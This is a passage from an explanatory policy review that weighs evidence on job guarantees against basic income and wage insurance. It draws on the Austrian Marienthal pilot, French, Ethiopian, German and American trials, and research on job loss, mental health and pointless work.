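INET Oxford's *Universal Job Guarantee Boosts Wellbeing & Eliminates Long-Term Unemployment* (2023), an early publicity briefing co-written by Kasy and Lehner, described the pilot as having "zero net costs". It forecast spending of €29,841 per participant per year, compared with about €30,000 for a year's unemployment benefits. Slides from a talk by Kasy and Lehner (2023) show that the forecast was the budget divided by the number of participants, so it did not measure actual spending. In an interview with SMF, a British think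 tank, Kasy said that the full cost data were not yet in.

The later estimates use spending records and compare participants with unemployed people in the other towns.

| Estimate | Extra public cost per participant per month | Participant's extra income per month |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 forecast | About zero | Not given |
| June 2025 paper, spending to December 2022 | €388 | €390 |
| June 2025 paper, spending to March 2024 | €242 | Not given |
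| February 2026 brief | €220 | €153 |
| Version accepted by a journal, February 2026 | €237 | €102 |

The forecast overstated the costs of both the pilot and the alternative. The state spent an average of €850 a month on each person in benefits and programmes in the other towns, or about €10,000 a year, compared with €1,092 a month in Gramatneusiedl. The €850 average includes months in which people were not claiming, but even a full year of claims would have cost much less than €30,000.

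Costs were highest in the first 18 months and then fell, so the estimate dropped from €388 to €242 when Kasy and Lehner added the later period. The June 2025 paper also projected that around 30% of programme spending would return to the state as taxes and social contributions, which would have offset most of the €242. The €220 in the 2026 brief is already net of taxes, so the estimate of spending must have gone up in revision. The pilot probably cost the state somewhat more than €200 a month per participant, after savings.

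The claim that participants' gains matched the cost has held up less well. The early starters were €392 a month better off in February 2021, but a year later participants were only about €136 ahead of people in the other towns. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), the version the journal accepted, puts the average gain at €102.

On those figures, giving each participant the €237 in cash would have raised their incomes by more than twice as much. The case for the jobs depends on whether the gains in wellbeing and the unsold output, such as free vegetables from a public garden, were worth at least another €135 a month. That is quite possible for people who had been out of work for years, but it would be harder to argue for someone who had other things to do.

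The pilot also had conditions that a national government would struggle to reproduce. It served a few dozen people at a time, with social workers, doctors and staff who could design a job around one person's bad back. A government offering 100,000 jobs would probably have to standardize them more. And because nobody in the study got the same money without a job, some of the improvement in wellbeing may have come from the money. Kasy and Lehner think €390 a month was too little to explain the improvement, but for the people still waiting, that amount would have been a rise of 44%.

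### Work against cash in a refugee camp

An experiment in Bangladesh separated the effects of work from those of income. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, recruited 745 Rohingya refugees from Myanmar who had no legal right to work. The researchers randomly assigned 149 of the camps' several hundred small blocks, each with its own local leader, to paid work, cash or a control group.

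The workers walked around their block four times a day and recorded what 15 neighbours were doing by marking pictures on a sheet, so the job did not require literacy. The work took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week on average, for eight weeks. They earned 150 taka a day, or about 450 taka ($5.30) a week. The cash group got 450 taka a week for answering a five-minute survey, and the control group got 50 taka for the same survey. These were large sums for people whose savings averaged 195 taka.

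The work raised an index of mental and social wellbeing by 0.21 points compared with the control group. Cash raised it by 0.06, which was too little to distinguish from no effect. Life satisfaction was the only part of the index that both work and cash clearly improved. The workers were 10 percentage points less likely to be depressed than the control group, reported fewer days of illness, and did better on memory and arithmetic tests. The work reduced the severity of depression by more than weekly counselling did over a year in another study, which was of Rohingya mothers.

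After eight weeks, Hussam and colleagues asked the workers the lowest pay they would accept for one more week of work, and their answers had real consequences. About two-thirds were willing to work for no pay. Of these, 77%, or about half of all the workers, would choose the unpaid work over an easy activity that paid 200 taka.

Some workers may have hoped that working for free would lead to another job. To test whether this hope explained the gains in wellbeing, the researchers gave some workers, chosen at random, a certificate to show future employers, and it made no measurable difference. Workers may also have given interviewers polite answers, but that would not explain why their memory improved.

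This is the most direct test of work against cash, because the two groups received almost the same amount of money. It also comes close to testing make-work, since the researchers created the job to study its effects on the workers. But the workers were told that better data would help aid organizations, so they had reason to think the job was useful. Hussam and colleagues found that the work made people feel more valuable to their families, and found little sign that its social side or its benefit to the community explained the gains. The evidence on what explained the gains is tentative because the researchers did not vary these features at random.

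A job was also especially likely to help people in the camp. Only 11% of the refugees had worked in the previous month, and they spent hours each day with nothing to do. The researchers excluded anyone who had worked in the past two weeks or was unwilling to work for two months, so the sample left out people who preferred to stay at home. In an earlier version of the paper, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2021) reported that the benefits were concentrated among men.

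The jobs also cost more to provide than the cash, even though both groups were paid the same, because someone had to train the workers, collect their sheets and check them for mistakes. If that added a third to the cost of the wages, the same budget could have paid the cash group 600 taka a week. Since 450 taka improved wellbeing so little, another 150 probably wouldn't have closed the gap, though it would have bought more food. Larger payments can have larger effects, as they did in the German basic income trial, which paid people €1,200 a month.

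### France's zero long-term unemployment territories

France has tried a job guarantee in many more places. A 2016 law let ten areas set up enterprises to hire any local resident who had been out of work for more than a year and wanted a job. A second law in 2020 extended the experiment to at least 50 more areas. By 2025 there were about 80, and their enterprises employed more than 3,000 people. Employees get a permanent contract at the minimum wage and choose their own hours. Their work includes repairing bicycles, growing vegetables, sorting waste and running small shops.

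Campaigners led by the anti-poverty movement ATD Fourth World had argued that the jobs would need little extra public money, because the state could pay wages with what long-term unemployment already cost the public. They estimated that cost at more than €15,000 a year per person in benefits, lost taxes and the wider costs of poverty.

In 2019 the government's finance and social affairs inspectors concluded that the savings were much smaller. Many of the people hired had not been receiving the main welfare benefits, sometimes because a partner had an income, so employing them saved the state little. In 2025 the Court of Auditors, which checks public spending, put the cost at about €28,000 a year per full-time job and judged the scheme expensive compared with other subsidized employment.

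Supporters replied that the official calculations covered too short a period and left out hard-to-count savings, such as those from better health and better school results for children. They also objected to judging new enterprises by their start-up years. These objections are fair, but nobody has shown that the missing savings are large enough to cover the full cost of the jobs. The disagreement matters because each job costs the state €13,000 a year if it recovers €15,000 of the €28,000, but €23,000 if it recovers only €5,000.

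Both figures are far above the Austrian one, which is less than €3,000 a year. They are not fully comparable with it, because the Austrian figure is an average over everyone who was eligible, including months when they had no job. But Austria also saves more when a long-term unemployed person starts work, because it would otherwise pay that person benefits for as long as they needed them. A job guarantee therefore looks cheapest in countries that already spend a lot on the people it employs.

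The French enterprises are not allowed to compete with local firms. This rule limits crowding-out, but it also rules out much of the work customers would pay for, and sales cover only a small part of the enterprises' costs. Official evaluators found that employees generally had more income and confidence than before. They also found that some of the first enterprises had hired faster than they could find work, leaving some employees with too little to do. The Austrian pilot avoided this by finding or designing a job for each person before hiring them.

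### Public works in Addis Ababa

The Austrian and French schemes were too small to change wages, but a programme in Ethiopia's capital, Addis Ababa, was large enough. It gave people from poor households part-time public work, mostly cleaning streets, maintaining drains and planting greenery. The city used a lottery to decide which neighbourhoods got the programme first, and Simon Franklin, Clément Imbert and colleagues (2024) used that lottery to measure the programme's effects.

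People in the programme did more public work and less private work, and their neighbourhoods became cleaner. The effect on wages was harder to measure because many people in Addis Ababa work outside their own neighbourhood. If some workers stop commuting to a neighbourhood without the programme because they now clean streets at home, employers there have to pay more to replace them, so wages rise in both places. A researcher who compared the two neighbourhoods could then find no difference in wages and wrongly conclude that the programme had not affected them.

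Franklin and colleagues used data on where people commuted to trace these effects, and estimated that private wages would rise by 18.6% once the programme covered the whole city. When higher wages and cleaner streets are included, the gains to poor people are about six times as large as the direct gains alone. The lottery directly supports the findings on public and private work, but the 18.6% estimate also depends on a model of how people choose where to work.

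Kasy and Lehner list this study among those that found positive effects on wages and employment. Wages did rise, but participants did less private work, and employers raised pay because the programme had taken some of their workers. Neither effect could be large in Gramatneusiedl, because participants had hardly any private work to give up and collective agreements set local wages. A guarantee open to everyone in a low-paid job would probably have effects more like those in Addis Ababa.

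## Trials of cash transfers and insurance for lost wages

In the Austrian, French and Ethiopian trials, nobody received the same money without a job. Researchers have tested cash on its own many times, mostly to find out whether people who receive it stop working. Most keep working, at least when the payments last only a few years. It is less clear whether cash makes people happier, because the two most thorough recent trials had conflicting results.

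### The German trial

In June 2021, 107 Germans began receiving €1,200 a month, tax-free, for three years. The money came from Mein Grundeinkommen, a charity that supports basic income and is funded by small donations. More than 2 million people applied. The researchers kept only those who were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and took home between €1,100 and €2,600 a month, and excluded the long-term unemployed. They sorted eligible applicants into groups of 32 similar people and drew two recipients from each group by lottery. The remaining 1,580 people served as the control group.

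In *Basic income and labor supply*, Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025) found in social security records that employment fell by only 0.3 percentage points relative to the control group, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Recipients reported working 1.3 fewer hours a week, and a few moved from full-time to part-time jobs.

These changes cut what employers spent on the average recipient by €145 a month. The recipient lost €54 of that in take-home pay, and the remaining €90 or so was lost public revenue. The estimate is rough because the researchers had records for only 99 recipients, and the true loss could be anything from nothing to about €225.

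The German recipients did not change employers more often than the control group, although supporters of basic income often predict that people will use the security to find better jobs. The recipients also sent fewer job applications, about one every six months compared with one and a half in the control group. Slightly more of them were in training or education, but chance could explain that.

The gains in wellbeing were much larger. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) found in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* that mental health improved by 0.31 standard deviations, sense of purpose by 0.25 and life satisfaction by 0.43. An improvement of 0.31 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to above about 62% of it. Recipients also felt more in control of their lives and spent an extra 1.3 hours a week with friends.

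These gains lasted. Six and 18 months after the final payment, recipients still had on average 91% of the improvement in an overall index of mental health and wellbeing. The exception was satisfaction with income, where the gain halved during the trial and then mostly disappeared.

All of these results come from participants' survey answers about themselves. The researchers had planned to measure a stress hormone in hair samples, but too few participants provided usable ones. Recipients might have exaggerated their happiness to promote basic income, though they were no more likely than the control group to support it. A more serious possibility is that disappointment among people who missed out on the payments explains part of some results. About half of the gain in purpose came from a decline in the control group. The control group's mental health hardly changed, however, so disappointment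 is a poor explanation for the mental health result.

### The American trial

The American trial was about ten times as large. OpenResearch, a nonprofit research group, compared 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 who received $50 a month. The participants were also aged 21 to 40 but were poorer, with an average household income of about $29,900. Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, helped fund the trial and had argued that technology might make a basic income necessary.

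*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the transfers reduced employment among recipients by 4.1 percentage points. Recipients earned about $1,800 a year less than the control group, not counting the transfers. Their partners also worked fewer hours, so for each dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They did not get better jobs, even though they could afford to wait for them, and the results rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour.

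Recipients were happier and had better mental health in the first year, but by the second they were doing no better than the control group on either measure.

| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in household income | 46% to 110% | About 40% |
| Employment | Down 0.3 points | Down 4.1 points |
| Weekly hours, from surveys | Down 1.3 | Down 1.3 |
| Mental health | Better, and stayed better | Better for a year |
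| Tax revenue lost | About 7.5% of the transfer | About 4% of the transfer |

The two trials' effects on work were more similar than their headlines suggest. The 4.1-point fall in the American trial lies within the German trial's margin of error, and the change in hours was almost the same in both. The German state lost more revenue because it takes a much larger share of each euro earned, while the American participants faced low tax rates.

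### Why only the Germans stayed happier

The difference between the German and American mental health results is too large for the small German sample to explain. Even the low end of the German range, about 0.16 standard deviations, is well above 0.028, the largest lasting improvement consistent with the American results.

Bohmann and colleagues think the main reason is that the German recipients controlled their own money. They lived alone when the trial began, whereas the average American household had three members. If three people share $1,000 equally, each gets $333. If this explanation is right, Americans who lived alone should have had more lasting gains. Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues (2026) found signs in *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* that the effects depended on household type, but their estimates for particular groups were mostly imprecise.

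Savings may matter as much. The Germans saved about €455 a month more than they would have otherwise, or around €16,000 over three years. The Americans spent nearly everything, and their net worth barely changed. This difference could help explain why the German gains outlasted the payments, since many recipients still had some of the money. Saving was easier for the Germans because 94% already had paid work, compared with 58% of the Americans, and because public health insurance covered most of their medical bills. If savings do explain the lasting gains, then cash did the most lasting good for people who were already fairly secure, the reverse of what economists usually expect.

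Bohmann and colleagues also suggest that the Americans lost some of the latent benefits of work by working less. This cannot explain much, because if 4.1% of recipients stopped working and each lost a full standard deviation of mental health, the average would fall by only 0.04 standard deviations.

### Other evidence on cash and work

American cities and charities have run many smaller pilots, and people on each side of the argument cite them. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income, reviews more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash strengthens employment. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), Corinth and Mayhew counted 122 pilots from 2017 to 2025, of which 30 were randomized and had published results on employment. On average, employment rose by 0.8 percentage points in those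 30 but fell by 3.2 points in the four with at least 500 recipients.

The larger pilots deserve more weight. Half of the 30 had no more than 151 recipients, and on average more than a third of participants dropped out of the research. If people whose lives were going badly were less likely to answer the final survey, the results could overstate or understate the effects of the payments. Large pilots can also have unreliable results. One in Los Angeles, with 3,202 recipients, lost track of 55% of its participants. Many pilots also took place during the pandemic or soon after it, when the job market was unusual.

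Finland's basic income experiment tested whether unemployed people avoid work because they would lose their benefits. Recipients kept the whole payment if they found a job, which made working much more profitable. In the first year they worked no more than other unemployed people. In the second they worked 78 days on average, six more than the comparison group, but the government had meanwhile tightened the rules for ordinary benefits, so the basic income may not explain the whole difference. Dropping the requirement to look for work did no visible harm, but letting people keep the payment after finding a job did little to increase employment.

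Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared the state with a weighted average of other states and found no effect on employment, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Some people may have worked less while others found jobs in the shops where Alaskans spent the money. Unlike the payments in any rich-country trial, the dividend is permanent and goes to nearly everyone, but in 2019 it was only $1,606, less than two months of payments in the American trial.

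In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly promised every adult in 44 villages about 75 cents a day for 12 years, and researchers compared them with villages that got two years of payments, a lump sum or nothing. After about two years, people who expected 12 years of payments were working no less in total, but they had moved from wage work to running their own small businesses. In a village where many people want to start a business but cannot borrow, cash pays for stock and tools. Americans who get $1,000 a month have less use for the money in this way, and the US trial found no clear rise in new businesses.

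The largest reductions in work occurred in four American experiments with a negative income tax between 1968 and 1982. A negative income tax pays a full benefit to people who earn nothing and gradually reduces it as they earn more. In a 1985 review, the economist Philip Robins estimated that husbands cut their work by the equivalent of about two full-time weeks a year, wives and single mothers by about three, and young people by about four. Part of the measured reduction was probably work that people did but didn't report, because families who declared more earnings got smaller payments.

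### Cash for people who lose their jobs

Most of these schemes paid people whether or not they had lost anything. Governments and employers also pay cash to displaced workers, and the rules for these payments affect how much a worker gains by taking a new job. Suppose someone who used to earn $1,000 a week can draw $450 a week in unemployment benefits, and a firm offers them a job at $700.

| Weekly income | While searching | In the new job | Gain from taking it |
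|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefit | $450 | $700 | $250 |
| Unemployment benefit, then wage insurance | $450 | $850 | $400 |
| Basic income of $450 | $450 | $1,150 | $700 |

Unemployment benefit gives workers the least reason to accept a new job, and many studies have found that more generous benefits lead people to stay out of work longer. Cohen and Ganong (2024) pooled 57 of these studies in *Disemployment Effects of Unemployment Insurance* and found that the published literature exaggerated the effect, because statistically significant findings were eight times more likely to be published than others. Correcting for this cut the average effect by a third. They calculated that the best American benefit would replace 28% of a worker's previous wage, whereas some earlier methods had implied that it should replace almost none.

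Severance pay shows that losing benefits on taking a job is only part of the reason people search longer. Workers keep their severance when they find a job, so it does not reduce the gain from accepting one. David Card, Raj Chetty and Andrea Weber (2007) studied Austrian workers, who qualified for two months' severance pay after three years with their employer. Those just over the three-year threshold found jobs 8% to 12% more slowly than those just under it, seemingly because they could afford to take longer. As in the American cash trial, the extra time did not lead to noticeably better jobs.

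This result is disappointing for anyone who hopes cash will help displaced workers find jobs that suit them better. But a family that can pay its rent during a job search is still better off, even if the worker ends up in the same job they would have found without the cash.

Wage insurance rewards a quick return to work. The United States has offered it since 2002, through its Trade Adjustment Assistance programme, to workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. It paid half the gap between the old wage and the new one for up to two years. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people who were just old enough to qualify when they lost their jobs with people slightly too young.

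Workers who qualified for wage insurance were more likely to have a job in the first two years. They also earned more in total over the long run, mainly because they spent less time out of work rather than because their wages were better. The subsidy may have tempted some people into bad jobs and left them there when it ended, which is a common worry about wage insurance, but on average the extra months of pay outweighed any such losses.

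Hyman and colleagues also calculate that the insurance paid for itself, even on conservative assumptions. In the example above, the government would pay the worker $150 a week, up to a limit of $10,000 in the programme's later years. Each week sooner that the worker returned to a job would save $450 in benefits and might bring in another $150 in taxes. The government would therefore break even if the average recipient went back to work about 17 weeks earlier. That is a lot for an average that includes people who would have taken the same job just as soon without the subsidy. But the programme's other main offer was retraining with income support that could last more than two years, so an earlier return to work could save many weeks of benefits.

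A Canadian trial in the 1990s was less encouraging. It offered displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. The offer raised full-time employment only slightly and saved little on unemployment benefits. Wage insurance may work better for older workers, who tend to face bigger pay cuts, or for people who would otherwise spend a long time on benefits. The American scheme has been closed to newly displaced groups since July 2022, when Congress let the programme's authority lapse.

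### From a trial to a national scheme

The German recipients got €1,200 on top of a typical income of about €1,900. If a machine had taken the job of someone with that income, the basic income alone would have left them with more than a third less than they had earned. The trial measured how people use extra money while their working lives continue. It could not measure whether cash makes up for losing an occupation, and neither could the American trial, although many of its participants were out of work. The workers in the wage insurance study had lost jobs, often in declining industries, but the subsidy helped only those who found new jobs.

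Only the Rohingya camp experiment compared cash directly with paid work, and it did so with small sums over eight weeks.

Three years of payments may also affect work less than lifetime payments would. The German recipients got €43,200 in total. For a 30-year-old who will retire at 67, that is worth about €97 a month over the rest of a career, and few people would give up a job for that. A permanent €1,200 a month would be worth 12 times as much. However, most people do not plan this carefully. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that their participants would have saved about 90% of the money if they had behaved as the standard economic model predicts, but they saved almost none. If people treat the payments as ordinary income, a short trial is a better guide to a permanent scheme than the model implies, though even they might hesitate to leave a job when they know the payments will stop.

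Taxes are a bigger omission, because donors or research funders paid for most of the trials. Giving €1,200 a month to each of Germany's roughly 70 million adults would cost about €1 trillion a year, nearly a quarter of the country's output. The net cost would be much lower, since most people would pay back some or all of the money in tax and the payment could replace some existing benefits. But tax rates would still have to rise. If someone now keeps €55 of an extra €100 earned and a new tax took another €25, they would keep only €30 and might decide the extra work was not worth it.

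The negative income tax experiments come closer to testing this, because withdrawing a payment as people earn more has the same effect as taxing their earnings. That may be one reason they found larger reductions in work. But even these experiments did not test how taxes affect better-paid people, who would provide most of the money.

A national scheme would also change wages and prices, which paying 107 people in a country of over 80 million cannot do. Employers might have to raise pay for unpleasant jobs, which would bring gains beyond those recipients reported in a trial. Landlords might raise rents once every tenant had another €1,200. And the German recipients may have been happier partly because they had more money than the people around them, which a payment to everyone could not provide.

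## What people lose with a job, and whether pointless work replaces it

Few people in the cash trials had just lost an occupation. Studies of mass layoffs follow people who had, so they better show what a cash payment or substitute job would need to make up for.

### Lower pay and earlier deaths

In 1993 the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan used Pennsylvania payroll records to follow people who had left a shrinking firm between 1980 and 1986 after working there since at least 1974. Years later these people still earned about 25% less than they would have if they had kept their jobs. The losses were large even for people who found work at similar firms.

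A minority of workers may account for much of that average. *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) studied West German firms that closed between 2000 and 2005 and found that workers' losses varied widely, with a small group suffering "catastrophic" declines. An average loss of 20%, for example, could mean that a quarter of workers lose 80% of their pay and the rest lose nothing.

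How much people lose seems to depend largely on how long they are out of work. *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses* (Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2025) found that workers who had little or no joblessness after a mass layoff lost no earnings on average, while those out of work for a long time had large and lasting losses. The size of the layoff matters too. Swedish firms generally dismiss their newest workers first, and *Reconsidering the Cost of Job Loss* (Cederlöf, 2025) used this rule to separate the effect of losing a job from differences between workers. It found that people who lost their jobs in small layoffs fully recovered, and that only mass layoffs led to permanent losses.

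These findings favour policies that get people back to work quickly, such as wage insurance. But some of the people who stayed out of work longest may have had poor prospects anyway, and hurrying them into a job might not have saved their earnings. It is also hard to predict from traits such as age and education who will be out of work longest. The Austrian pilot's rule of offering a job after nine months is a crude way to find these people, and by then some of the harm has happened.

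Job loss can also shorten lives. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Sullivan and von Wachter matched the Pennsylvania records to death records and found that long-serving male employees died at 1.5 to 2 times the expected rate in the year after a layoff. Twenty years later, their death rate was still 10% to 15% higher than expected.

The smaller, lasting increase in the death rate does more harm than the early spike because it continues into old age, when deaths are common. If four in 1,000 men of a certain age normally die each year, doubling the rate for a year adds four deaths per 1,000. If the rate instead stayed 10% to 15% higher for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would die between 1 and 1.5 years earlier.

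Firms might lay off their least healthy workers first, which would produce the same pattern. To check this, Sullivan and von Wachter also looked at everyone at the shrinking firms, including those who kept their jobs, and got consistent results. They caution that Pennsylvania had a severe recession in the early 1980s, so the effect on a typical laid-off worker may be smaller. Other studies found more deaths after job loss in Sweden but no such effect in Finland.

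Sullivan and von Wachter calculate that lower earnings could explain 50% to 75% of the long-run increase in deaths after job loss, and less stable earnings another 20% to 25%. If so, replacing the lost income might prevent most of the increase. But the calculation uses the correlation between earnings and mortality, and people can earn less because they are ill, so it may overstate the effect of income on deaths.

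Evidence from Denmark gives some reason to doubt that money is the whole explanation. Despite the country's generous benefits and public healthcare, a study cited by Chan and colleagues found that deaths among displaced workers rose by 79% in the year of a plant closure and were still 11% higher 20 years later. Other research they cite suggests that money does help. Depression rose almost four times as much after plant closures in the United States as in Europe, and more generous unemployment benefits in American states weakened the link between unemployment and suicide.

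### Marienthal and the latent benefits of work

Marie Jahoda thought that losing a job did psychological harm beyond the loss of pay. Her theory grew out of research in Marienthal, where the textile factory closed in stages in 1929 and 1930. About three-quarters of the village's 478 families had nobody in work when Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld, Hans Zeisel and their team studied them.

The researchers collected time diaries, counted library loans and watched people walk down the main street. Library loans had halved in two years, although people had more time to read and the library had stopped charging. About two-thirds of the men stopped at least twice on their way down the street, but only one in ten women did. The women still had households to run. Many men could hardly say how they had spent the day.

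Jahoda later argued that people take jobs for the pay but also get latent benefits, such as routine and company. People can find these elsewhere, but a job provides them without their having to look. On this theory, even a dull or unnecessary job could help someone, as long as it got them out of the house and among other people.

Marienthal was also extremely poor, which makes it hard to tell how much of the harm came from losing the latent benefits. Families that the researchers called "unbroken" had about 34 schillings a month for each adult or equivalent, while the apathetic ones had 19. The psychologist David Fryer later objected that lack of money causes most of the harm, because it stops people from planning their lives.

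Unemployed people's wellbeing probably suffers both from the loss of income and from the loss of other things a job provides. Chan and colleagues describe an Australian survey of unemployed people in which financial strain was the best predictor of poor wellbeing. Lack of status, time structure and shared purpose also helped to predict it, but lack of social contact and regular activity did not. The survey looked at people at a single point in time, so some of them may have felt that their lives lacked structure because they were already depressed.

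### Retirees, lottery winners and choice

Retirement usually doesn't harm people the way unemployment does, which suggests that they don't need a job to get the latent benefits. Chan and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, reviewed research on several groups of people who do not work or could afford not to. In one study of retirees, about 70% showed little change in wellbeing when they stopped working, about 25% got worse and then recovered, and about 5% steadily improved. The study included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring, so it may have missed some who did badly.

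Some retirees replace what work gave them. Volunteering for an hour or two a week is associated with better health and a stronger sense of purpose, and more hours add little. Healthier people are also more likely to volunteer, so the association may overstate the benefit. Still, if volunteering provides even part of that benefit, people may not need a full-time job to get much of what Jahoda described. But retirement also speeds up the decline of memory and other mental abilities, which shows up less in surveys of happiness.

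Chan and colleagues think much of the difference between retirees and the unemployed comes from whether they chose to stop working. Between 20% and 30% of retirees say they had to stop, often because of illness or a layoff, and they are less happy and healthy than those who chose to. The difference remains after researchers adjust for health and income. Similarly, in one study, mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job did worse than mothers who had a job but wanted to be at home.

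Lottery winners can more easily afford to quit their jobs than most people, but 85% to 89% kept working in American and Swedish studies. The average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000 in today's money, which is not enough for most people to retire on, but in one American study the average was $7.2 million. Many Swedish winners took some unpaid leave or cut their hours. Winners were more likely to keep working if they found their jobs psychologically rewarding, so this is better evidence that people value good jobs than that they would value any job.

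Chan and colleagues conclude in their review that purely material help such as a basic income is "valuable but highly insufficient". They left out trials of basic income, so the review cannot establish that conclusion. In the German trial, the payments increased people's sense of purpose, but this doesn't refute it because most of those people already had jobs.

Chan and colleagues also worry about people who depend on someone else for money. When couples divorce after age 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%, partly because many women gave up paid work to raise children. People who lived on a basic income would be similarly vulnerable to government cuts, as would people in guaranteed jobs unless they could find other work.

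### When the unemployed reach pension age

Some people go from unemployment to retirement without working again. In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011) used a German survey in which the same people were interviewed every year from 1984 to 2009. They compared 696 people who retired after at least two years of unemployment with about 2,100 who retired from a job.

Average life satisfaction stayed at about 7.2 out of 10 when people who had been working retired, but rose from 6.1 to 6.5 when the long-term unemployed did. The daily lives of the unemployed changed little, and their average income rose by only 6%. Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014) quotes a summary of the published study that puts their gain in life satisfaction at around 0.3 points, about twice the gain newlyweds experience.

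Hetschko and colleagues explain this by social norms. People expect able-bodied adults of working age to have a job, and the unemployed expect it of themselves, but nobody expects it of pensioners. Men gained more consistently than women, which fits this explanation if the expectation to work is stronger for men. Sullivan and von Wachter also found that job loss had little effect on mortality for men close to retirement age, though these men had fewer years of earnings to lose.

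This is a problem for most of Jahoda's theory. Unemployed people who retired got no new routine, colleagues or tasks, but felt better anyway. Of the five latent benefits, only status clearly changed. Choosing to retire is not a good explanation either, because many of the unemployed had to retire as soon as they qualified for a pension. Hetschko and colleagues found that the gain was even larger among people whose retirement was outside their control.

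The researchers go too far, though, in calling the norm "solely responsible" for the lasting harm of unemployment. Reaching pension age also ends the uncertainty about finding a job, and it replaces benefits that could stop with a pension that lasts for life. Relief from having to look for work is a less likely explanation. For most of the period, unemployed Germans aged 58 and over could already draw benefits without searching, and the gain remained after adjusting for whether people had been looking for work.

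If norms matter this much, a government can help someone by giving them a job that other people respect, or by letting them retire early. East Germany's older workers and the Ruhr's miners could retire early, but people would hardly accept a healthy 30-year-old as retired.

Norms can also weaken when many people are out of work. A British study found that unemployment did less harm to people's wellbeing if their partner or many people in their region were unemployed too. But in Denmark, job loss increased deaths more where local unemployment was high. When unemployment is widespread, losing a job may be less shameful but more dangerous, perhaps because new jobs are harder to find.

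### Work that seems useless

Someone in a make-work job has a routine and a wage, but may know that nobody needs the work. The anthropologist David Graeber claimed in 2013 that huge numbers of people spend their working lives on tasks they secretly think are pointless. A 2015 YouGov poll seemed to support this: 37% of British workers said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world.

Larger surveys with a more modest question have found far fewer such people. *Socially Useless Jobs*, by Dur and van Lent, uses answers given in 2015 by 27,000 workers in 37 countries. Of these workers, 8% disagreed that their job was useful to society, and another 17% were unsure. The share who disagreed was 11% in business and 3% in the public sector. In European surveys examined by Magdalena Soffia, Alex Wood and Brendan Burchell, the share of people who rarely or never felt they were doing useful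 work fell from 7.8% in 2005 to 4.8% in 2015, although Graeber had argued that pointless jobs were multiplying. Whether people felt their work was useful was also closely related to how managers treated them, so a worker can feel useless in a job that plainly needs doing, such as cleaning.

People who think their job is useless are less satisfied with it. Dur and van Lent found that, among workers who care about being useful, those who thought their job was useless scored 0.77 points lower on a seven-point scale of job satisfaction. After adjusting for pay and other features of the job, the gap was 0.52 points, about as much as people lose from having an insecure job. The gap was roughly half as large among people who did not care about being useful. Since the average worker scored 5.3, most people who think their job is useless probably still score above the middle of the scale. But some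 of those who minded most may have already quit.

Dur and van Lent compared 31 countries and found no relationship between strict job protection and the share of workers who consider their jobs useless. This is weak evidence, because the comparison included earlier surveys with a coding error. Their *Corrigendum*, published later in 2019, raised the share of useless jobs from 6% to 12% for 1989 and from 6% to 10% for 2005, but left the 2015 results unchanged. Job protection may also preserve unnecessary jobs that such surveys miss, because the people in them may believe in their work, as the locomotive firemen did.

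In an experiment by Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Drazen Prelec (2008), students stopped working sooner when they could see that their work was for nothing. The students were paid $2 for the first Lego figure they built and 11 cents less for each further one. When the finished figures stayed on the desk, students built 10.6 on average, stopping when the pay was about 95 cents a figure. When the experimenter took each figure apart while the student built the next, they built 7.2, stopping at around $1.30.

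In another of their experiments, students searched sheets of paper for pairs of letters. They completed about nine sheets when the experimenter looked over each one and filed it, fewer than seven when the experimenter added it to a pile without looking, and about six when the experimenter shredded it immediately. Ignoring the work reduced their output almost as much as destroying it. The tasks lasted less than an hour and measured effort rather than wellbeing, so they cannot show how someone would feel after a year in such a job.

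Germany's "one-euro jobs" allow a closer comparison of make-work with no work. People on benefits did public tasks for an extra euro or two an hour, and the law allowed only work that nobody would otherwise have paid for. Andreas Knabe, Ronnie Schöb and Joachim Weimann found that participants were more satisfied with their lives than other unemployed people, but less satisfied than people with ordinary jobs. The participants may have been more cheerful or capable to begin with, so the work may not explain all the difference.

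A job of doubtful value is therefore probably better than unemployment for many people, though worse than a job they believe in. The refugees in Bangladesh who would work for nothing had heard that their data would help aid organizations. Similarly, a fireman who thought a second lookout prevented accidents could take pride in his job. That would have been harder for a General Motors worker doing crosswords in the jobs bank.

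### What unemployed people say they want

*What Do Unemployed Workers Want?* (Lehner 2026) analyses the answers of 1,215 unemployed Austrians to a 2021 telephone survey about guaranteed jobs and guaranteed income. The guaranteed job would be voluntary, in local non-profit work, and open to anyone unemployed for over a year. The guaranteed income would go to everyone and replace existing social benefits. Each respondent heard that both schemes would pay the same randomly chosen amount, either €1,000, €1,500 or €2,000 a month after tax.

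| Monthly payment | Support guaranteed jobs | Support guaranteed income | Would take the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000, about the average unemployment benefit | 73% | 53% | 34% |
| €1,500, a low wage | 88% | 63% | 69% |
| €2,000, a middling wage | 91% | 71% | 84% |

Among people who had a view, 60% supported both policies at €1,500, 28% wanted only the jobs, and 2.5% wanted only the income. People in poor health were more likely to support each policy. The few who opposed both had better health, higher benefits and more prestigious previous jobs.

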